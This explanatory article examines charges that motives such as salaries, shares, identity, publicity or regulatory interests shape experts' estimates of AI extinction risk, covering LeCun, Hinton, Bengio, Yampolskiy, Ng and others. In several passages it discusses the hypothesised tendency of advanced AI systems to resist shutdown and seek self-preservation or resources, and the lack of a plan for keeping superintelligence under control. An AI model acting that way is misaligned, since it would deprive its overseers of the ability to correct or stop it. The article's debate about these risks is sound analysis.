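# Motivated reasoning and conflicts of interest alleged behind low AI risk estimates

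## What the two charges claim

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree about how likely the technology is to wipe out humanity. Some put the probability so close to zero that they think it should not affect what companies or governments do. Others put it at 10% or more. There is also a dispute about motives. The charge against low estimates is that people arrive at near-zero figures because of their salaries, shares, professional pride or dislike of regulation, not because of evidence. The charge against high estimates is that people warn of catastrophe because warnings bring them publicity, funding or an edge over competitors. A person's stake in an estimate is whatever they stand to gain or lose if others believe it, including self-respect.

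### The estimates

The disputed figure is often called P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on the web forum LessWrong, and reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It has never had one agreed meaning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They reserve "existential" for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Estimates also differ in the period they cover, and some assume that an AI more capable than people has been built. A researcher who thinks such a system is a century away can consistently give a tiny estimate for the next decade and a large one for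 what happens once it is built.

Yann LeCun's estimate is near the bottom of the range. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, roughly the Nobel Prize of computing, with two other researchers for the neural-network methods behind today's AI. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he called the idea that people might accidentally create a superintelligence they couldn't control "just preposterous", as Kahn reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (2023). In April 2024 he put the risk below 0.01% and said an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out. By October 2026 he had his own company, AMI Labs, and was still not worried "at all", as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

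Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize with him, puts the chance of extinction over the coming decades at 10% to 20%. He repeated the figure in a *Guardian* interview that a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), summarised that October. In June 2024 he had given more than 50% as his independent impression and 10% to 20% all things considered, which presumably takes into account that other informed people disagree with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reproduces the post. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential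 Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts this figure with LeCun's to show how wide the disagreement is.

The lower end of Hinton's estimate is a thousand times LeCun's. Part of that gap may come from people answering different questions, since Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Hinton's covers several decades. But definitions are unlikely to explain most of it, because LeCun rejects the scenario itself.

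None of these figures comes from a calculation that someone else could repeat. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research. Hinton replied, 凤凰网 reports, that he is not predicting anything. He gives a number to convey that the danger is real and serious, much as one might tell a passenger that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over. A month earlier he had told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate and 1% a silly one, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). He also said that nobody knows how to work out a sensible figure. People's wishes can affect any estimate they reach by judgement, whether it is 15% or 0.01%.

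### Motivated reasoning and conflict of interest

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how wishes affect reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning, and separates the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion still look for reasons to believe it. They search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new theories. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than past failures, and may work out why their personality suits academic life. They do not notice that their search was one-sided, or that with a different hope they could have argued the opposite from the same memories.

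Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. Kunda stresses that it has a limit, because people want a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often accept a conclusion they dislike when they cannot construct one. This constrains people strongly on a question like whether a bridge has collapsed, but much less on AI extinction, where both sides have decent arguments they could present to such an observer. A researcher who would like the risk to be small can point to the turbojet, which sounded frightening in 1930 but which engineers made extremely reliable, an analogy LeCun used in 2023. A researcher who would like the risk to be large can point out that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

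Money is only one possible source of such wishes. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review the later research and think motivated reasoning is probably strongest when a conclusion touches a person's identity or self-image, though they want more studies to confirm this. If they are right, a retired professor who spent forty years building neural networks and owns no shares could have as strong a motive as a chief executive. They also treat the wish to be accurate and the wish for a particular conclusion as separate, so an expert who sincerely and strongly wants to get the answer right may also strongly want it to be a particular one.

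A conflict of interest, by contrast, is a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. This best-known definition comes from the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which a committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew up in 2009 for doctors and researchers with ties to drug companies. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as sound research or the welfare of patients. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. Policies mostly deal with income because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee did not think it more corrupting than the rest.

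By this definition, a researcher can have a conflict of interest without giving way to it, so saying that they have one is a judgment about their situation, not about them. Some professionals respond to such concerns by pointing to their record, but the committee replied that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives. Others ask to be judged on their decision, regardless of their finances. The committee replied that most people who rely on a decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred, which for an estimate of extinction risk could mean after humans are extinct.

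Conflicts of this kind are common on both sides of the AI debate, and they exist even if the people who have them weigh the evidence fairly. LeCun drew a salary from Meta in 2023 and is now building a start-up. Huang sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models. Hubinger works for a company that was preparing to list its shares when he published his estimate. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, but his public reputation is tied to his warnings.

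Motivated reasoning happens in a person's mind, while a conflict of interest comes from the person's position, so either can occur without the other. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee drinker who hears about a study finding that coffee is unhealthy. The drinker has a motive to find fault with the study but no conflict of interest, because nobody relies on the drinker's judgment of it. A surgeon who owns shares in an implant maker but still picks the best implant for each patient has a conflict of interest without motivated reasoning.

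### Insincerity, bias and selection

When critics say that an interest explains a risk estimate, they may mean that the speaker is lying, is fooling himself, or already held the view and got the job because of it. Each claim requires different evidence, but people shift between them in public arguments.

The simplest accusation is lying. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made it in a June 2023 essay that Kahn describes. He borrowed the economic historian Bruce Yandle's distinction between "Baptists", preachers who want alcohol banned out of conviction, and "Bootleggers", smugglers who want it banned because a ban is good for business. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe in AI doom, while his Bootleggers talk it up to get rules that protect their position and hold back their rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the regulation that covers them to their own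 benefit.

Insincerity can also lower a public estimate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear inside AI companies "is not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, some public statements from those companies understate what the speakers think. Marcus, a long-standing sceptic who considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy, accepts that at least some of the companies believe what they say on this subject. LeCun told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

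Kunda describes self-deception, which leaves less evidence than lying. A leaked email can expose a liar, but a biased person believes their own public claims, so their private emails agree with the press releases.

In cases of selection, people hold the view before they take the position. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes in passing that worries about extinction were part of what motivated many founders of AI companies. Such a founder's shares cannot explain the original belief, though they may help sustain it. Hiring can also select for low estimates. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense will happily join a company that builds AI as fast as it can, while someone who puts the risk at 50% may turn the job down. The staff will then give lower estimates than outsiders do, even though nobody has changed their mind.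 Journalists add to this selection effect when they book one guest who puts the risk at 0.01% and another who puts it at 99%, and leave out the researcher who says 3%.

### Four claims in one

A complete charge of lying or self-deception, in either direction, contains four claims:

1. The person has a stake in the estimate.
2. The stake favours the kind of number the person gave.
3. The stake moved the number, so that without it the person would have said something else.
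4. The number is therefore wrong.

A charge of selection replaces the claim that the stake moved anybody's number with one about who gets hired or heard.

Most published charges establish that a stake exists but not that it affected anyone's estimate of the risk. After reporting LeCun's view that companies in favour of licensing want to crush open-source competitors, Kahn remarks that it is "probably no coincidence" that LeCun's employer, Meta, had "planted its flag firmly in the open-source camp". Kahn describes Meta's interest fairly, but does not say what LeCun thought before he joined the company or what he would have thought at a university. Benthall opens by noting that extinction is back in the news just as AI companies approach their stock-market listings. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that anyone raised an estimate because a listing was near. Benthall goes on to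 criticise the concept of extinction risk on its merits, which is a separate and better argument. LeCun's own remark to Forlini, that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", also alleges a motive without showing that it affected their estimates.

LeCun and Marcus both think the alarm about AI is overblown, but they disagree about whether it makes AI companies richer or poorer. LeCun says that when Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talk about AI killing everyone, they hurt their own industry with "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Marcus says that investors put in billions more each time somebody raises the alarm. Until that disagreement is settled, critics can cite the same Anthropic shares as a reason to distrust either a high risk estimate or a low one.

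It is harder still to show that the stake changed the estimate. People very often already believe, on other grounds, what they want to be true, and such a belief leads them to doubt contrary evidence just as a wish would. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. They describe one experiment that tried to get round it. Participants stated beforehand whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of an invented study, some knowing its results and some not. Prior beliefs and wishes each contributed to the biased ratings. An interview with LeCun or Hinton offers no such controls. If Hinton is right that nobody knows how to produce a neutral estimate, there is also no agreed figure to compare either man's estimate with.

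Even if a person's financial interests have shifted their risk estimate, only evidence about AI can show that the estimate is wrong. Risto Uuk, for instance, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and anyone who dislikes the paper he wrote with Swoboda can point that out. But they observe that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely, and any reader can check this in the articles they cite. The same applies to Huang's complaint about Hinton. Huang has about as large a financial stake in public confidence in AI as anyone alive, but Hinton himself acknowledges that nobody knows how to derive such an estimate.

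## The charge against low estimates: money, identity and regulation

One blunt charge against low estimates is that money biases them. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people find it very hard to accept that a product may be unsafe when their careers, funding and stock options depend on it. He writes that any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest. Other critics suspect that people play down the risk to avoid regulation. Still others think that researchers who have spent their careers on AI cannot bear to believe that it might do terrible harm.

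### Salaries and shares

According to Yampolskiy, developers are afraid to concede that AI might be dangerous because they may then have to spend more on safety, which would slow them down and let competitors overtake them. They could also face a moratorium or a ban. He cites the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that a man will struggle to understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. He also compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which for years told the public that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies, which rejected concerns about fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better".

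Yampolskiy says the oil companies knew the truth and hid it. This is a different accusation from Sinclair's, because the man Sinclair describes doesn't know the truth. Yampolskiy calls AI risk sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings", so he presumably doesn't think most of them are lying. His ethics panel would not settle whether they are biased, because a conflict of interest exists whether or not it sways anyone.

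Yampolskiy does have one piece of more direct evidence. When a paper on deliberately malicious AI came out, some senior researchers contacted its writers, worried about its effect on funding for AI research. So at least a few people in the field judged a warning by what it might cost them. But Yampolskiy does not report what those researchers thought of the risk.

Conflict of interest is also only the last of six kinds of scepticism on Yampolskiy's list. He thinks some sceptics have never read the literature on AI risk, and others know how to build AI but have never studied its safety, much as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put the emergency exits. Someone like that could give a near-zero estimate without any financial stake in AI. He has no way of telling how many sceptics are biased and how many haven't read the literature.

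Two years later, Yampolskiy was more cautious. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), he and Ambartsoumean wrote that they could not "in good faith comment" on whether any sceptic had a hidden agenda, and suggested that readers look into motives on both sides.

### LeCun at Meta

Journalists and opponents have been less careful with Yann LeCun. According to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025), he joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013. He also held a chair at New York University, and he listed both jobs in his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*).

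In 2024 LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* carried a headline calling this the attitude to expect "from any company with so much skin in the AI game", but the article does not return to the accusation. 80 Level reported the dismissal alongside LeCun's praise, in the same interview, for AI's profitability at Meta.

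Some of the accusations against LeCun came from people he was arguing with. In October 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped lead a call for a pause in AI development, told him that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone", DailyAI reported. When LeCun described himself in May 2024 as a scientist and not a business person, Elon Musk said LeCun was "just following orders", according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

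LeCun told Musk that Musk didn't understand how research works, and said that he himself had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. He replied to Tegmark that the people doing "massive corporate lobbying" were the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two days later he posted that at least one big technology company was releasing its models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk". The papers show only that Meta let him do research, and praising his employer's honesty does little to make him look independent of it.

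Meta did have a stake in low estimates, because it gave many of its models away, which would be reckless if such models might lead to a catastrophe. A company cannot recall a model once strangers have copied it. Kahn reports that in 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta to ask whether it had released its LLaMA model irresponsibly, after the complete model leaked online. Billy Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for *TIME*, notes that open release also put pressure on Meta's rivals, and that some of LeCun's critics think it could become dangerous as AI grows more capable. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and chief lobbyist, made similar points in public to LeCun, its chief scientist. Clegg said in July 2023 that many of the existential warnings concerned models that "don't currently exist", as Fortune (2023) reported.

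But LeCun also said things that suited Meta much less. In June 2023 he told The Hub that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Meta's own Llama, were "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that they would disappear within five years. In January 2024, the month Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would try to build artificial general intelligence, LeCun told TIME that these models were not a path to human-level AI. If he had mainly been protecting Meta's share price, he probably would not have criticized its flagship technology in this way.

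LeCun may also have influenced Meta more than Meta influenced him. By his account in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders argued every week about whether to release Llama 2 openly. He was vehemently in favour, and Zuckerberg eventually agreed. If that is right, LeCun's opinions partly explain why Meta took the position that Kahn thought was no coincidence. But this is his own recollection, and the statements his critics quote all date from after he joined the company, so they can't be compared with what he thought before.

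LeCun's arguments are easier to assess than his motives. He told TIME that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire, he said, because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but solitary, do not. In his view, people will set the goals of AI systems and will have no reason to include domination. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argued that nobody needs to build in a drive for self-preservation or resources, because a machine will pursue both as steps towards almost any goal. The main question is therefore whether engineers can specify goals well enough to prevent harmful steps of that kind, and the answer does not depend on LeCun's salary.

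LeCun also thinks that if engineers cannot make advanced AI safe, they will not build it. As examples, he told The Hub about the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which people abandoned as too dangerous. The AI researcher David Krueger gave a reason to doubt this in his April 2023 article *Facing AI extinction*. He wrote that many people might deploy a system that had a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1% chance of killing everyone. LeCun's examples are some evidence for his view, but nobody stood to make that kind of money from nuclear cars. His claim that language models cannot reason or plan has held up less well, given what later models do.

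In 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun used the argument from motive himself. He told people not to listen to chief executives who predict that AI will destroy jobs, because such executives have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful (Fortune, 2026). If that is reason enough to ignore them, Musk could ignore LeCun on the same grounds when LeCun was Meta's chief scientist. LeCun now has a different stake, because he is building a company on the premise that his former colleagues chose the wrong kind of AI.

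### Regulation and the tobacco comparison

The regulation version of the charge goes back at least to 2018, when Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published two papers on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Baum explains in *October Newsletter* that the first paper lays out the problem of what he calls politicized scepticism and the second looks for solutions. He uses the term for doubt expressed in public to achieve something other than a better understanding of the subject.

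His model is the strategy that tobacco companies adopted in the 1950s and other industries later copied in debates over acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. A company that follows it only has to persuade politicians and the public that the science is too unsettled to justify regulation yet, without proving that its product is safe. Industry usually finds allies among people who oppose regulation on principle.

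Baum thought this could work even better for AI. The people who know the most about AI are the ones who build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had also studied its effects on the lungs. Climate scientists can demonstrate the greenhouse effect in a laboratory, but nobody has equally simple physics for intelligence, so the doubts may last much longer. Many academics already held these doubts sincerely, so AI companies would not have to invent them.

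Baum looked for politicized scepticism in 2018, however, and found only hints of it. Nobody was running advertising campaigns to promote it. In a survey of 45 projects that aimed to build general AI, only two dismissed concerns about the risk. Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, who had recently been executive chairman of Google's parent company, had played down superintelligence, and Baum thought corporate scepticism was the kind most likely to affect policy. He also suspected some academics of protecting their field. AI had lost funding before when grand promises failed, as in Britain after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, and talk of superintelligence sounded like another one. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and accepted that regulation might do more harm than good.

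His argument is mostly about how companies could use scepticism, and less about where it comes from. If a professor reaches a near-zero estimate through honest work and a lobbyist later quotes it to a senator, the lobbyist's motive is not evidence about the professor's.

By 2023 some people with low estimates were openly fighting regulation. Marc Andreessen's essay on Baptists and Bootleggers was partly an attack on it. DailyAI reported that LeCun accepted regulation of products, and thought it necessary for something like driver assistance, but opposed regulating research and development, especially through limits on computing power. Anyone who thinks the risk is negligible has a good reason to dislike rules meant to prevent it, so LeCun's low estimate could have led him to oppose the rules just as easily as his dislike of the rules could have made him want the risk to be small.

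People whose estimates and politics don't line up this way are more informative. If a dislike of regulation were the main cause of near-zero estimates, few people who favour strict AI rules would give them. Some do, including several of the AI industry's harshest critics.

### Denial and loyalty to the field

Russell, who wrote the leading AI textbook, is often cited for the view that AI researchers are in denial. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treats his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as proof that top scientists now take AI safety seriously. In an article he based on the book, Russell complains that well-known researchers have put great effort into "various forms of denial" instead of serious debate. One of them argued that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

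Russell spends most of the article answering such arguments. When he does guess at a motive, he suspects "tribalism", an instinct to close ranks when outsiders seem to be attacking the field, rather than money or regulation. He was reacting to a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which said that "no race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". The report astonished him because, to his knowledge, AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

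This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than a list of shareholdings, because it concerns how people argued. Researchers who normally believe in their field's progress suddenly doubted it when doubt was convenient. Still, the example depends on how one reads the claim that a "race of superhuman robots" was probably impossible. It may have been meant to mock films rather than to rule out every machine smarter than a person.

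Clever people can also make bad arguments about AI risk without wanting any particular answer. Krueger thinks researchers dismissed the risk mainly for cultural and historical reasons. After several rounds of hype came to nothing, most of them stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question, researchers took them for ignorant science-fiction fans. Krueger had heard the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed his colleagues had good reasons not to worry. If many of them assumed the same about their own colleagues, the whole field could settle on a near-zero estimate that nobody had checked.

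### Bengio's account of changing his mind

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, has described the identity version of the charge from his own experience. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he explained how he came to fear a technology he had worked on since 1986.

He writes that for most of that time he did not think about how anyone might misuse his results, because his systems were so far from human abilities. When AI moved into industry, he became interested in its effects on society. He worked on the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. So he supported regulation while he was still relaxed about extinction.

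In 2019 he read *Human Compatible* before it came out. He says he understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not digested "what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He also reasoned that human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off, that people would enjoy large benefits long before then, and that it was hard to design safety measures for systems nobody had yet invented.

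Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language, which he had not expected so soon. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, though OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had spent two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now thought, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

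Bengio also accepted Hinton's argument that digital systems can copy knowledge to one another far faster than people can talk, so machines that matched human intelligence would quickly exceed it. During the winter and spring of 2023 he grew more worried and signed an open letter calling for caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

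New evidence could account for most of this change. In 2019 Bengio accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous but thought it was remote, and in 2023 he learned that it might be close. It's less clear why he waited until 2023 to read much more about the danger when he had already accepted Russell's argument. A remote danger is easy to leave to other people, but Bengio suspects there was another reason too. Most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and find it painful to think that the work might be destructive. He believes that human nature pushes them to dismiss the thought or take comfort in reassuring arguments. This resembles Ziva Kunda's account, in which people's wishes affect which evidence they look for.

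Bengio's memory of his own reasoning is weak evidence, though, because he wrote the essay after he had changed his mind, when his earlier calm seemed to him a mistake that needed explaining. Someone who read the same book in 2019 and still saw no reason to worry in 2023 would probably remember that calm as good judgment. LeCun told The Hub that he had been thinking about these questions for a long time. He attributed Hinton's change of mind to surprise at how fast AI was progressing, and did not suggest that Hinton had been avoiding anything before.

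Bengio's account is also less of a confession than it can be made to sound. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying so. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built a career and an identity around the idea of doing good. He was describing how hard it is to change one's mind, not repudiating his career.

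He thinks bias can affect people on both sides, and he writes that it is most likely still affecting his own thinking. He asks both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty, and he objects to people who are sure of doom as well as to those who ridicule it as science fiction.

He also tells a story about two physicists that suggests a more innocent explanation for some low estimates. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and considered it conservative to play that down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. A scientist with Fermi's habits might speak of a 10% risk as if it were hardly worth mentioning, out of professional caution about unproven claims.

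### Critics of the companies who dismiss extinction

Some people who dismiss extinction risk are hostile to AI companies. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. Both regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have spent years exposing AI products that don't work as advertised, and argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

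Yampolskiy's argument about salaries and stock options cannot explain these views. Gebru lost her job over her criticism of language models. A wish to avoid regulation cannot explain them either, at least for Gebru and Bender, who want governments to control AI companies more tightly. Yet their position on extinction is close to that of Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. DailyAI reported that he called the subject a distraction from more immediate risks before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Gomez has an obvious commercial stake in that view, but Gebru does not, so people can evidently hold it without one.

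Critics of the industry may have a different stake in low estimates. On his blog Schneier on Security (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a camp of "reformers" who oppose the extinction narrative and criticise AI firms. He sees the debate as partly a contest over power and resources. Money that a foundation spends on preventing extinction can't go to research on biased algorithms, which gives reformers a reason to want low estimates. But this stake is much smaller than a block of Meta shares, and it sets them against the companies.

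The identity version of the charge is more flexible. Bengio's form does not fit Gebru or Bender, who have never claimed that large language models were a gift to humanity, but a person can also build a career on exposing hype. For such a person, admitting that AI might overpower humanity would mean admitting that the companies are right about how powerful their technology could become, which might well make near-zero estimates attractive.

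Baum proposed a broader version, which Yampolskiy quotes. Superintelligence could threaten anyone's sense of self-worth by surpassing them, so some people might reject information about it even if the information was true. That could apply to Bender, but a superintelligence would surpass Hinton and Bengio too, so this threat cannot explain why they disagree with her.

Critics of the industry also have an obvious reason to want high estimates, because the possibility that AI might kill everyone is one of the strongest arguments for governments to rein in AI companies. Gebru and Bender, though both critics of the industry, refuse to make that argument.

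## The charge against high estimates: publicity, market advantage and careers

Gebru and Bender's refusal makes sense if talk of extinction helps AI companies, and many other critics believe it does. These critics became much louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger backed him with his own estimate of more than 10%, and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations disaster or calculated fear marketing.

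Neither man had said much that was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had given much the same warning. Those warnings had drawn far less attention, so anyone who planned Coxon's post as publicity could hardly have relied on it getting the attention it did.

Critics suspect several different motives behind warnings of high AI risk. Some think that warning of danger advertises a product's power, and others that talk of extinction is a useful distraction from the harm AI already does. Some suspect that big companies want safety rules to shut out rivals, and others that raising alarm brings attention and jobs. Evidence against one of these ideas may not count against the others.

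### Andrew Ng's list of incentives

The fullest statement of the charge is The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter that the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote to readers of his newsletter. Ng asks why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, which he regards as closer to science fiction than to science. He names five incentives:

1. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to put heavy regulatory burdens on their competitors, including those that release their models openly.
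2. A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to interest investors, who may reason that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot.
3. Alarm is a cheap way for a person or a company to get attention and seem relevant.
4. It lets people play the saviour. A company can promise that its AI, unlike its rivals', will be safe, and a legislator can promise to protect the public from a danger that colleagues ignore.
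5. New rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply with them. Ng points to a conflict of interest of this kind in a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

These incentives belong to different people, and some of them conflict. A start-up seeking funding may want excited investors but not expensive rules. A company that presents itself as the saviour has to say that its own AI will be safe, whereas Hubinger said publicly that his employer did not know how to control what it might build. If his post was marketing, it was marketing of the second kind and worked against the fourth.

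The fourth incentive has some academic support. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed the public safety statements of leading generative AI companies and concluded that the way the companies talk about safety strengthens their legitimacy. Because a close reading of such statements shows only how a company presents itself, it can't establish whether the people who wrote them believed them.

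Ng also describes how an honest person might end up with an inflated estimate. Someone gets attention or praise for a mild remark about the dangers of AI, so their next remark is stronger. After a few such steps, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, an effect psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. Ng says he has seen praise make people more alarmist, though he doesn't name anyone.

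This part of his letter would be the easiest to test. If he is right, people who warn in public should raise their estimates over the years faster than equally informed people who keep their views private. The comparison group is necessary because AI has also become far more capable over the same years, which could worry even experts who had never received any praise. The same process could also make low estimates harder to revise. A researcher who calls extinction talk preposterous gets applause from a different crowd and then has to stay consistent with that remark. Ng himself had argued in his Halloween letter the year before that exaggerated fears of AI cause real harm.

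He concedes that it is hard to guess why any particular person acts as they do. He therefore usually argues about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source models, rather than about its supporters' motives. He declares his own loyalties to the AI community and to open source, and thinks arguments about substance should matter most. By that standard, the temptations his letter describes do not show that extinction is science fiction, which needs a separate argument.

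### Danger as an advertisement

In 2026 the commentators mostly focused on Ng's second incentive. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), used the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly complained that stories of rogue AI agents bring press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, joked that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some of your work emails.

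The idea that warnings about AI risk serve as publicity is somewhat plausible. Outsiders find it hard to judge how capable the next model will be, so they look for signs, and fear among engineers seems hard to fake. An investor who hears the warning can take it as evidence that the technology is powerful and ignore the risk of extinction, since extinction would wipe out every investment alike.

Seymour adds that the danger gives a company a reason to exist. People ask why anyone would build something they think has a 10% chance of killing everybody, and the builders answer that if they don't, less scrupulous people will. According to Seymour, such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. On this reasoning, a higher risk estimate makes the work more important and the need for money more urgent.

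Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio says that their warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". The charge is easier to defend if nobody has to prove intent, but it is also much less relevant to the estimates, because Hubinger might have said 10% even if no listing were planned.

Seymour's separate argument against the number is that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so it cannot form the further goals, such as self-preservation, that the extinction scenario requires. He accepts that researchers may describe a model as if it had goals when this predicts its behaviour well. That concession may be enough for the people he criticises, because a system that reliably acts as though it wants to stay switched on would be dangerous whether or not it wants anything.

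If warning about AI's dangers works as advertising, the warnings should come mainly from people with something to sell, grow louder before those people raise money, and draw a good response from buyers and investors. Anthropic's planned listing fits the prediction about timing. AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, which casts doubt on the prediction about the response. Axios compares the warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, which few people would take for an advertisement. The matter can be settled only by measuring what investors and audiences do after a warning.

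In a May 2026 interview reported by Angelo (2026) in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, LeCun advised people to listen to economists rather than chief executives about predictions of mass job losses. He mentioned extinction only to say that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then cause human extinction.

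That advice is compatible with his later remark that extinction talk is terrible marketing. A chief executive who predicts that AI will do the work of half a company's junior staff is describing a product that employers might well pay for. It's harder to think of a customer who would pay more for a system because it might kill them. If LeCun is right on both counts, the theory that warnings of danger help sell AI explains warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction.

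### Distraction from present harms

Ng leaves out one common suspicion, perhaps because it comes mostly from people who want more regulation than he does. After Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September 2026, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that existential risk gives such men a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already causes. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum had begun to oppose new data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

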